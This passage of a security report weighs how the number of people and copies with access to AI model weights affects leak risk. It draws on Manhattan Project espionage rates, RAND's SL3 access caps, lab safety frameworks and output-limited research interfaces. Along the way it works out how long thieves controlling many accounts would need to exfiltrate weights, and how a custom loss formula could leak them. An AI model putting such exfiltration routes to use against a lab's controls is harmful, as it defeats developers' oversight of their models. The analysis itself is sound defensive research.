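| 1,000 researchers share one store and each keep a copy | 1 | 1,000 | 1.005 |

The risk of a leak through private copies grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers if they all keep one, but does not grow if none of them do. A laboratory that wants to expand access could therefore avoid much of this added risk by making private copies unnecessary, for instance by giving researchers enough computing power next to the central store.

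The first two rows also assume that researchers can't open the store to others. If 1,000 researchers each created ten sharing links a year, and one link in 10,000 was misconfigured so that it exposed the weights, the central store would produce one extra expected exposure a year. The risk would then grow with the number of people, even with no surplus copies. BornCity, citing Wiz's findings, notes that Microsoft's cloud service had no official way to track links of this type, which would have made central monitoring difficult. It is safer to block such links on any account that holds weights.

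The number of separately managed systems is probably a better measure of risk than the number of locations. Sacra's *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency* counts eight cloud providers and 18 regions in Fireworks' network. One provider's regions usually share a permission system, so a single team can apply the same rules to all of them. Each additional provider has different settings that someone has to learn and check. An error in a shared template could expose the weights in every region at once, but if all the regions hold the same model, that is no worse than exposing one.

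The damage from an exposure also depends on how long it lasts, because outsiders need time to find the data. The last row of the table has about one new exposure a year. If each stayed open for three years, like the Microsoft link, about three would be open on an average day. If the security team scanned daily and closed each one within 24 hours, the average would be about 0.003. A laboratory would have to cut the number of copies a thousandfold to get the same reduction. But scanning works only where the team knows to look, and it is least likely to know about forgotten copies.

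When a laboratory stores several models in one central account, a single misconfigured link can expose everything in it. Microsoft exposed private backups this way because they were in the same account as files meant for the public. A laboratory can avoid this by having one central team manage a separate account for each model and another for public files only.

A developer's central store also doesn't protect copies the developer has sent to other organizations. Mistral lost its model through a customer's employee, which could have happened even if Mistral had configured its own storage perfectly. Each organization that receives the weights adds at least one separately managed system, and its staff decide how many more copies to make.

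## Spies in large secret weapons programs

Secret weapons programs offer another test of these models, because some gave thousands of people access to secrets a foreign government badly wanted. The best documented is the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The number of known spies in the whole project almost exactly matches what Quist's rate of 1 in 100,000 predicts. At the laboratory that designed the bombs, the rate was about fifty times higher.

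### Spies per head in the Manhattan Project

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's size differ because some count the people employed at its peak and others count everyone who ever worked on it. Wellerstein (2013) gives both figures in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, using a once-secret personnel report. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. They had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and about 610,000 by the end of 1946. Turnover explains most of the difference between the peak and the total. Wellerstein assumes that about 17% of the workforce left each month and had to be replaced.

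The bombs' designers worked at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico. Wellerstein's graph of contractor employment shows a couple of thousand people there at most, but it leaves out soldiers and visiting British scientists. At least three of the four known spies at Los Alamos belonged to one of those groups. The site's whole population, including families, is a safer headcount. It grew from about 3,500 at the end of 1943 to 5,700 a year later and 8,200 at the end of 1945. These are estimates, because the Army kept the number secret and took no census until 1946.

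Historians agree on at least five Soviet sources inside the project.

| Spy | Job | Main access | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist at Los Alamos | Most of the bomb's design, and part of the uranium enrichment process | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Shapes of the explosive charges and how to cast them | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Design of the plutonium bomb | 1995 |
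| George Koval | Army radiation monitor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio | Production of nuclear materials | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | The circuit that fired the detonators | 2019 |

That is one spy for every 97,000 people who had worked on the project by August 1945. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one would expect 4.9 spies. The close match is partly luck, since the count depends on whom one includes. Adding Clarence Hiskey, a Chicago chemist who met a Soviet intelligence officer, and Russell McNutt, an engineer at the company that designed one of the enrichment plants, would raise the rate to 1 in 69,000.

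The spies were also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Los Alamos had four among at most 8,200 people, or at least 1 in 2,050. If the rate there had been 1 in 100,000, the expected number would have been 0.08, and the chance of four or more independent spies would have been less than one in 500,000. The rest of the project had between one and three known spies among more than 470,000 people.

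Comparing these figures with the peacetime ones requires converting them to annual rates. If 17% of workers left each month, the average worker stayed about six months, so 485,000 people add up to roughly 240,000 person-years. Five spies in that time is a rate of about 21 per million people per year. The population figures for Los Alamos suggest about 11,000 person-years by August 1945, which gives a rate of about 360 per million per year. The rate among people who worked on the bomb must have been higher, since about a sixth of the residents in mid-1944 were children.

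The Los Alamos rate of 360 per million is far above the 10 per million suggested earlier as a starting point for AI laboratories, but it is within the range of 100 to 1,000 used to test the hypothetical laboratory. At the Los Alamos rate, there would be about a 10% chance each year that at least one of that laboratory's 280 people with access betrays it. Los Alamos is an extreme case, famous partly for its spies, so a typical laboratory should expect a lower rate. Historians have also had eighty years to find these spies, so the count is more complete than most peacetime counts.

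### Why Los Alamos had so many

In 1941, Britain secretly decided to begin research on an atomic bomb. Within days, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Very few people can have known about the decision by then, but limiting access did not keep it secret because one of them was already a Soviet informant.

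The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) points out that the spies who got into the Manhattan Project worked for the Soviet Union, a US ally, and not for Germany or Japan, which the United States was fighting. All three governments faced the same workforce and broadly the same security rules, but the Soviet Union had many more ideological sympathizers among American and British scientists and soldiers, some of whom saw helping it as a duty. The rate of leaks per person with access therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the people who have access, and an AI laboratory could be nearly immune to one government's recruiters but vulnerable to another's.

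Spies were also recruited through family ties, which violates the models' assumption of independence. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified Seborer as a member of a spy ring that included two of his brothers and probably a sister-in-law. Their contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trade agency in New York and a college friend of the eldest brother. Greenglass joined a different ring, run by his sister's husband, Julius Rosenberg. The FBI looked for links between the two rings and found little more than a mathematics class that Rosenberg had taken with one of the Seborers. One recruiter with a trusted relative or friend could bring in several people, none of whom looked riskier on paper than their colleagues.

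Hurried vetting made it easier for spies to get in. By 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names against its files, as Wellerstein notes, and the big plants rejected many applicants. But the Army assigned Seborer to the project because of his engineering training, although all his siblings had moved towards the Communist Party. In 1949, the commander of the Navy laboratory where he then worked recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. The slower peacetime check had found the connections that the wartime check missed or ignored, but no sign of spying.

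Fuchs, a German refugee with a communist past who had become a British citizen, joined the American program through Britain. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable, so the security of the whole program depended in part on how carefully Britain had investigated a few dozen scientists.

All four Los Alamos spies arrived in 1944, when the population there grew by more than half. This fits the idea that each new person with access poses more risk when an organization expands faster than it can vet people. But four is a small number of cases, and Fuchs had been spying since 1941, so he did not become a spy because of American haste. Soviet interest in the laboratory was also growing at the time.

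### Position and headcount

The four spies did very different amounts of damage. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) considers Fuchs by far the most damaging. He helped to develop the theory of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives to start a chain reaction. He had earlier worked out the theory of the control system for the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions, and he knew something about the work of each. Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb designer, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

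Greenglass and Seborer held the same Army rank in the same division and saw much less. Greenglass knew how workers shaped and cast the explosives. Seborer's group developed the circuit that made all the detonators fire at once. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, judges that the two had access to useful but limited information of about equal value.

By contrast, The New York Times reported in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies and had helped Moscow copy the bomb quickly. Carr replies that, according to job records, Seborer worked in groups that handled circuits and test measurements and had no role in making plutonium or enriching uranium. In 1956 an assistant director of the laboratory wrote that someone in Seborer's later division could have deduced the basic principle of implosion, which is far less than one would need to know to build the device.

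What Seborer gave the Soviets remains unknown. Needleman told a friend that Seborer had given them "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But Klehr and Haynes quote a 1947 message from KGB headquarters that describes the ring as hardly used. They suggest that the ring may have worked for Soviet military intelligence before the KGB took it over. Seborer's job records are better evidence than either statement of the most he could have given away, but they can't show whether he gave it away.

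Most of the workforce had no comparable information to give. Tens of thousands of people built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state, without knowing what the plants were for. *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021) quotes a typist at a uranium plant who was surprised to learn from the news about Hiroshima what she had been working on. A spy among the machine operators could not have described the bomb, only the buildings and the dials.

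Koval was the exception because he measured radiation levels around the site, which let him see many parts of the plant despite his low rank. Each operator saw only one part. The closest equivalent at an AI laboratory is probably a system administrator.

A rough calculation shows how much it helps to limit broad access. Suppose 5% of the people at Los Alamos had access as broad as Fuchs's, and everyone there was equally likely to be a spy. The chance that at least one of four spies had such access would then be about 19%. It may have been bad luck that Fuchs did. It may also have been because intelligence services look for well-placed people, in which case the 5% were more likely to be spies than everyone else and the true chance was higher.

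Everyone at Los Alamos had passed a security check, but an attacker's interest made some of them much more likely to become spies than others with the same clearance. This weakens an assumption behind Quist's formula. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* treats every holder of a secret as equally likely to betray it, because each has a clearance and nobody under suspicion should have one.

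### Groves's compartmentalization

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, regarded compartmentalization as the heart of its security. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. This limited what any one spy could learn. Groves also thought it kept scientists working on their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity about other people's. Secrecy also let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the program.

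At most sites the rule worked roughly as Groves intended. At Los Alamos he accepted a compromise, because the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that scientists would solve problems faster if they could discuss them freely. Badge colors distinguished scientific staff and other key people from technicians and clerks. Technicians received only the information their tasks required, while staff members could attend a weekly meeting about the laboratory's work. The compromise probably sped up the design of the bomb, but it also meant that one disloyal member of the scientific staff could learn about nearly everything.

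The laboratory's security also had smaller gaps. Its rules allowed safes to stay open during working hours as long as an authorized person was watching them, and its groups lent each other staff. In the spring of 1945, Seborer's group lent him to the physicists who were preparing to measure the first atomic test, then asked for him back as one of the two men it needed most urgently. Within two weeks the physicists were asking for him again, and he was present at the test that July. Each loan had a good reason but let him see another part of the project. Researchers at an AI laboratory can accumulate access in the same way if nobody removes their old permissions when they change teams.

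Compartmentalization also created safety risks. Some workers at Oak Ridge did not know that storing too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Groves's organization had to tell people more so that they could work safely. Borpujari describes a general form of this trade-off, in which including more people makes it easier to combine what they know but also makes leaks more likely.

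Borpujari describes a middle category called "open secrecy", in which an organization tells people that a secret exists, or tells them part of it, without revealing the rest. Most plant workers, for example, knew that their work was secret and important to the war. There is some evidence that trust affects loyalty. In a 2005 study of high-technology firms that Borpujari cites, employees who handled secrets under strict procedures felt more obliged to protect them than employees whom the firm shut out entirely. Similarly, a laboratory that lets researchers use a model freely but not copy its weights may lose less goodwill than one that gives them no access to the model.

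Borpujari treats the Manhattan Project as a success in managing secrecy, and the bomb did surprise the public and most of the people who had helped to make it, though not Stalin. A program can therefore look secure to its own employees while spies pass its reports to its most dangerous rival.

### Programs of other sizes

A. Q. Khan's case involved far fewer people. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering company that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Although he had only a limited security clearance, he spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo in late 1974, helping to translate secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers.

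Pakistan based its enrichment program on those designs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The size of Urenco's total staff explains almost nothing about the leak, which needed only one subcontractor, one short assignment and one person who could read both languages. The weakest link was the consortium's checks on a translator. A colleague had reported suspicious behavior, and the Dutch authorities had begun to restrict Khan's work before he left, but by then he had seen what he needed.

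Bletchley Park, the center of British codebreaking, was much larger. At its peak in early 1945 it had about 9,000 staff, including those at its outstations. The public did not learn of its success against Germany's ciphers until the 1970s, and Germany never seems to have had a source there. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow, including some about German plans on the eastern front. By his own account, he took papers that were waiting to be destroyed. Some historians also suspect that he gave the 1941 warning about the British bomb, which he denied.

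People outside Bletchley could also betray its secret. Leo Long, an officer in military intelligence in London, read material based on the decrypts and passed it to a Soviet agent. Every office that received the decrypts had people who could leak them, so counting only the codebreakers would understate how many people effectively held the secret.

The Soviet bomb project is the clearest example of a very large program with no publicly known penetration. Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 people. No Western agent is publicly known to have been inside its weapons laboratory before the first test in August 1949. Western intelligence did learn from informants that a chemical plant in occupied East Germany was making purified calcium for the project, so some information leaked through a supplier.

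| Program | People | Spies expected at 1 in 100,000 | Known spies | Known spies per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to August 1945 | 485,000 | 4.9 | 5 | 1 in 97,000 |
| Los Alamos only | 8,200 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 in 2,050 |
| Bletchley Park | 9,000 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Soviet bomb project | 600,000 | 6 | 0 | none known |

The larger programs in this table have fewer known spies per head, but that doesn't mean size made them safer. Their headcounts include huge numbers of builders and plant workers, and in the Soviet case many prisoners, who knew very little. The two smaller headcounts are mostly people close to the secret and their families or support staff. If only 10,000 people in the Soviet project knew anything worth stealing, then at a rate of 1 spy per 100,000 people we would expect 0.1 spies, so finding none would not be surprising.

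Even if all 600,000 counted, the Soviet record would be weak evidence of a low rate of spying per holder. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 and every spy eventually became known, the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. But an intelligence service with a source might keep the name secret indefinitely. Soviet scientists also lived in closed towns under constant surveillance, so one who wanted to help the West would have struggled to find anyone to tell.

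The West probably had no good source inside the Soviet bomb program. A CIA estimate from September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. This suggests extreme isolation can work, at least against attackers who have few sympathizers inside. But an AI company can't infer from this how many of its own employees, who travel and talk to outsiders, would respond to a recruitment attempt.

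### Undetected spies, and designs that fit in the memory

By August 1945, no one had caught any of the four spies at Los Alamos. The rule of three, applied to 11,000 person-years without a known spy, would have put the rate below about 270 spies per million people per year with 95% confidence. That limit would have been too low because it counted only known spies. The four known today imply a rate of about 360, and there may have been others.

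The number of known spies then rose slowly over seven decades. Until 1995 the public knew of only two at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. That year the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had decrypted in the Venona program, and the cables identified Hall. In 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory listed three spies on its website, with a possible fourth known as Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus never existed and that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall. Evidence against Seborer emerged in 2019, so the laboratory now counts four spies, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025).

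These discoveries depended heavily on luck. Decrypted cables led investigators to Fuchs, whose confession led them to his courier, who named Greenglass. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied in the project's Canadian branch, was exposed when a Soviet code clerk defected in 1945. Seborer appears in none of the decrypted cables. The FBI learned about him in the mid-1950s only because Needleman confided in a fellow communist, Jack Childs, who was an FBI informant.

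The FBI then held back from a full investigation because too many questions might have exposed Childs. It kept the case secret for decades. Klehr and Haynes pieced it together from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands in FBI files, and from notes that a journalist had copied from KGB archives. Unreleased files may contain similar cases. An AI company's own government might likewise know of a leak for years without telling the company.

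The atomic spies are a closer match for leaks of training techniques than for leaks of model weights, because they could memorize or sketch much of what they knew about the bomb. Greenglass drew the molds for the explosives, and Fuchs could write down the results of calculations he had helped to make. Searches at the gate could not have stopped them, whereas an AI laboratory has a chance to detect or block the copying of a file of weights.

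The Soviets also gained from having several sources. Their scientists could compare Hall's account of the plutonium bomb with Fuchs's and worry less about errors or deliberate deception. A thief with one working copy of a model's weights gains little from a second, so the first successful theft matters more for weights than it did for the bomb.

A spy in the bomb project also stayed useful only while he had access to it. By 1947 KGB headquarters was complaining that Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had moved to other jobs and could no longer report on the work. Someone who copies a model's weights can leave the next day and still have the whole model, but would need access again to copy its successor.

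A spy's rank at Los Alamos limited the damage he could do. A machinist could give away only what he learned from his own work, and Moscow needed a physicist for the rest. But anyone who can copy a model's weights can take the entire model, whether or not they understand how it works. A junior administrator with permission to read the file could do as much harm as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did. Even a famous researcher could not leak the weights without that permission.

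## Expert judgement on how many people should have access

A laboratory can't use records of past spies to determine how many people can safely have access to its weights today, because the attackers, the defenses and what is worth stealing have all changed. The most detailed attempt to draw on current expertise is RAND's 2024 study, which rests mainly on interviews with 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six government national security staff who specialized in information security, six prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats.

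In informal interviews, RAND asked experts about methods of attack, defenses and priorities, but its published list of questions includes none about how risk changes with the number of people with access. The experts also estimated how feasible each attack was, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The final scores therefore reflect the rough center of the experts' opinions rather than a mathematical average.

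Interviews like these can reveal dangers that incident records miss, because some of the experts knew of state attacks that never became public. But the interviews can't measure a per-holder rate, and a different 32 people might have given different answers. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, and they agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Their views varied widely on how easily an attacker could recruit or plant an insider, and the number of people with access probably matters most for those attacks.

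The table gives the chance, in the experts' rough collective judgment, that a single operation would succeed.

| Method | Crime syndicates (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and other cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

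These figures are far higher than a betrayal rate of 10 per million people per year, but they are for a determined attacker targeting an average technology company with only basic security. An operation also counts as a success if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remain. By contrast, a betrayal rate based on spy records is an average over millions of people, most of whom no recruiter ever approached.

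The scores also don't depend on how many people the attacker could approach. Suppose one person in 50 would accept a bribe. An attacker who could approach 50 people would have a 64% chance of finding at least one who would accept, compared with 33% for an attacker who could approach 20. In practice the chances would be lower, because anyone who refused might report the offer.

### The dispute over the "low tens"

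RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a company should authorize to access its weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts this number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many people took each side or where they worked. Knowing where they worked would help, because staff at AI companies would have to work under the restrictions, while government specialists have probably seen more of the attacks.

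Only the claim that the cut is unnecessary contradicts the first group's view of the risk. Someone who calls the cut infeasible or unjustified may accept that it would make a leak less likely but think the drawbacks are too great. Gekker and colleagues write that overly restrictive rules for staff can slow research, put off talented recruits and create single points of failure, as when the only person who can fix a problem is on holiday.

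The experts could agree on how risk grows with the number of people and still disagree about the cut in access, because they may assume different rates of betrayal. Under the independent-holder formula, going from 500 people to 30 lowers the annual risk of betrayal from 0.5% to 0.03% if the annual rate is 10 per million people, and from 39% to 3% if it is 1,000 per million. An expert who assumes the lower rate might see little reason to disrupt research, while one who assumes the higher rate would want to act at once. RAND reports no estimates of the rate, so we can't tell how much of the dispute comes from this.

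### RAND's caps

Despite the disagreement, RAND put numbers in its benchmark for SL3, the first level that aims to stop insiders. At SL2, the whole of the relevant development team may have access. At SL3, the limits depend on what people can do with the weights:

- **100 people** may run code of their choice on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- **50 people** may have direct access on an isolated network.
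- **20 people** may make copies.

No third-party service may have access. RAND doesn't say whether the three groups can overlap, so the total could be from 100 to 170.

RAND does not derive a risk curve or show a calculation for any of these numbers. They may be a compromise, since RAND says it looked for reasonable numbers when experts disagreed. Only the cap on copying is close to the low tens. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, RAND gives 50 accounts, not 100, as an example limit on output-limited access. It seems best to treat the caps as rough indications of scale. The study doesn't suggest that a company with 25 people able to make copies is much less safe than one with 20.

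Capping the number of people with output-limited access matters mostly against an attacker who has taken over many accounts, because the output limit itself stops a lone thief. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out up to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 130 years to remove a file the size of Kimi K3. An attacker controlling 50 accounts would need about two and a half years, and one controlling 100 would need about 16 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, which would cut the time to about three months with 50 accounts and seven weeks with 100.

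SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop stronger attackers and include all the SL3 controls, but RAND doesn't lower the cap on the number of people with access at either level. Instead, it adds independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 it also recommends screening people with direct access about as strictly as the US government screens those who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. Against the most capable states, then, RAND relies more on limiting what each person can do than on having fewer people.

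The caps also leave out many people who effectively have access. For example, RAND sets no limit on the number of engineers who can edit the code that guards the weights. Better security can even increase the number of people with effective access. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. Some of them may need enough control over the company's systems to be able to expose the weights.

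### Why a shorter access list leaves other routes open

RAND warns that different kinds of attack can often act as "independent paths" to the weights, meaning that any one of them may be enough, not that their probabilities are statistically independent. Spending more to defend against one kind of attack therefore doesn't make up for a gap in the defenses against another. Similarly, shortening the access list doesn't remove unneeded copies of the weights or fix a flaw in the server software.

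Suppose 400 people at a laboratory have access to a model's weights, and each has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a leak. The laboratory also faces a 2% yearly chance of a leak through a forgotten copy and a 3% yearly chance of one through a software flaw. These figures are invented.

| Change | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Cut the holders from 400 to 20 | 5.1% |
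| Keep 400 holders, but remove the other two risks | 3.9% |
| Do both | 0.2% |

Removing 95% of the holders lowers the total risk by only about 40%. The same cut would lower it by almost 95% if the laboratory had already dealt with the forgotten copy and the software flaw. Cutting the access list might therefore achieve little at first for a laboratory with weak security, and more as the rest of its security improves.

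In practice the routes overlap somewhat. People make the extra copies, so a laboratory with fewer authorized people will probably have fewer copies to lose track of. But an expert who thinks most of the danger comes from software flaws has good reason to expect little benefit from limiting the number of people with access, at least until someone fixes those flaws. RAND found that its experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which of them mattered most.

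They agreed overwhelmingly about one technical measure, confidential computing, which uses a protected area of a chip to decrypt the weights and run the model. The chip can block any program that would release the file. In 2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for routine use with AI models. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-resistant device for storing and running the weights eighth. Better background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness. Limiting the number of people with access is in neither top ten, although the agenda repeats RAND's advice to reduce that number.

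If such hardware works, people can use a model without being able to copy it, so they no longer count as effective holders. Much of the dispute over the low tens would then be irrelevant. The 2026 agenda is only partly independent support for this approach, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote it and also worked on RAND's study.

### What companies have committed to

Since 2024 a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They cover every aspect of risk management, not only security, and measure what companies have written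 down, so a company with a low score might still guard its weights well.

The wording of the commitments is a bigger problem for judging how well the weights are protected. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell what a company had promised or whether it had kept its word. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

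Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It put the standard into effect that same month for the release of Claude Opus 4, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders in general.

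Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, would reduce the number of people who effectively have access to the weights, without setting a limit. Staff would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that don't give them direct access to the file. The company also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

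Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on using its models. If those controls also covered copying the weights, no one could leak them alone, and the number of people with access would matter much less.

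But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The first version of the policy was stricter. In it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

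OpenAI links its safeguards to what a model can do. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High capabilities trigger security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones. OpenAI (2026) published another framework in May to show how it meets new legal requirements, and said the earlier one was still the foundation of its approach.

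Neither company seems to have published the number of people who can access its weights, and Google DeepMind refers only to "many people" when describing its own security. Outsiders therefore can't compare any of the three with RAND's caps. Regulators could if developers reported their numbers confidentially, as proposed, but they would also need a way to check those numbers. Gekker and colleagues say practical methods for verifying compliance with AI security standards are still lacking.

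### How secure the laboratories are now

Public estimates of laboratories' security levels are also rough. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were at about SL2. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues estimated that, with private investment, AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They expected SL5 to take at least five years and to need active government support.

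If those periods run from 2026, the typical laboratory had not yet reached SL3 when the estimates were made, and it probably lacked some of RAND's controls on insiders, whether or not it met the caps. But the estimates are not about any particular company, and they may describe how long each level takes when starting from scratch. They also come from the agenda's own text, not from its survey of experts. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and the agenda discloses that the firm could profit from its recommendations.

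The little public evidence available suggests that some companies could be far above RAND's caps. Habryka's guess of 2,000 to 3,000 people for Anthropic and its cloud partners is more than ten times RAND's maximum of 170. But RAND's caps cover only people with permission to use the weights, while Habryka's guess is not limited to them, so a company could meet all three caps and still have thousands of effective holders.

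## Central computing sites with remote access for researchers

A developer can add researchers without adding people who can copy the weights by keeping the weights at one guarded site and letting researchers work with them remotely. Researchers send in questions, data or programs and receive only results. RAND's caps on the number of people with direct access then matter less, because most researchers never get direct access. Whether the risk still grows with the number of researchers depends on how much else can leave the site with the results.

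### RAND's three designs

RAND describes three designs for the copy-resistant interfaces that SL3 requires.

In the most restrictive arrangement, researchers can use only functions that the security team has reviewed. For everyday use, a function takes in text and returns the model's reply. For further training, RAND proposes two functions for trusted researchers. The first runs the numbers that represent a text through the model and returns the output of its final layer. The researcher works out how that output should change and sends those changes to the second function, which returns the matching changes to the input.

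Reviewing such functions is harder than it sounds. RAND warns against letting researchers choose their own loss, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. An engineer could write a formula whose score encodes one of the model's weights, then run it again for the next weight.

The output-limited design lets approved researchers run any code on the weights but restricts how much data comes out. RAND's example is a server with two connections, one that only takes in code and data and another that returns results at up to 400 kilobytes an hour. Even a malicious program can't exceed the limit, so nobody has to understand every program that runs.

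The third design is an isolated room where engineers can run any code and see unlimited results, but only on computers with no outside connection. Guards make sure nobody carries a storage device in or out, so people can take away only what they remember or write down. Someone writing two characters a second would need about 4,000 years to copy 250 gigabytes. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold that much, so the design depends on the search at the door. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand.

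### How long an output limit delays a thief

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte at sixteen bits per weight. A thief could keep only four bits of each weight, or 250 gigabytes in total, and still have a fairly good model, so RAND advises developers to set their limits on that assumption. With RAND's suggested allowance of one gigabyte a month, a single account would take about 21 years to copy out that much, but 50 accounts working together would take five months.

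RAND also suggests limiting the total data that leaves the system each year, for example to 1% of the size of the weights. For this model the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need 25 years whether he controlled one account or 5,000. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that such a cap limits how much can be stolen over a data center's connections, whatever the method of attack.

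| Limit | Most that can leave in a year | Time to remove 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 0.4 gigabytes | About 630 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 gigabytes | 71 years |
| 1% of the file a year in total | 10 gigabytes | 25 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one account | 12 gigabytes | 21 years |
| 5% of the file a year in total | 50 gigabytes | 5 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, 50 accounts | 600 gigabytes | 5 months |

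The 5% figure is RAND's example for SL4. At that level, the limit covers every outside connection and is enforced by hardware, such as cables that can't carry data any faster.

RAND offers these numbers as illustrations, and they don't quite agree. Fifty accounts using their full allowance would remove 60 times as much as the 1% cap permits. RAND also writes that researchers under the hourly limit could read no more than about 100 bits a second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 890 bits, or 110 bytes, a second, so RAND may have written bits where it meant bytes.

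Whether a site limits output per researcher or in total matters more than the exact number. With personal allowances, doubling the number of researchers halves the time a thief who controls all their accounts needs to copy the weights. With a cap on the total, extra researchers don't help the thief, though each researcher gets a smaller share of the output. A laboratory that expects to add many researchers should therefore cap the total, and can still use personal allowances to divide it.

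Each site's cap limits only the data leaving that site. If five sites hold the same 250-gigabyte model and each can release 10 gigabytes a year, a thief who has broken into all five could take a different part from each and have the whole model in five years instead of 25. Adding sites can therefore speed up a theft even under a strict cap, whereas adding researchers does not.

A thief might also need less than the whole model. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the weights. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Under the 1% cap, a thief could remove a quarter of the four-bit version in about six years, and newer models would probably have surpassed it by then. A thief using fifty accounts with monthly allowances could do it in about five weeks.

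### What the limits cost researchers

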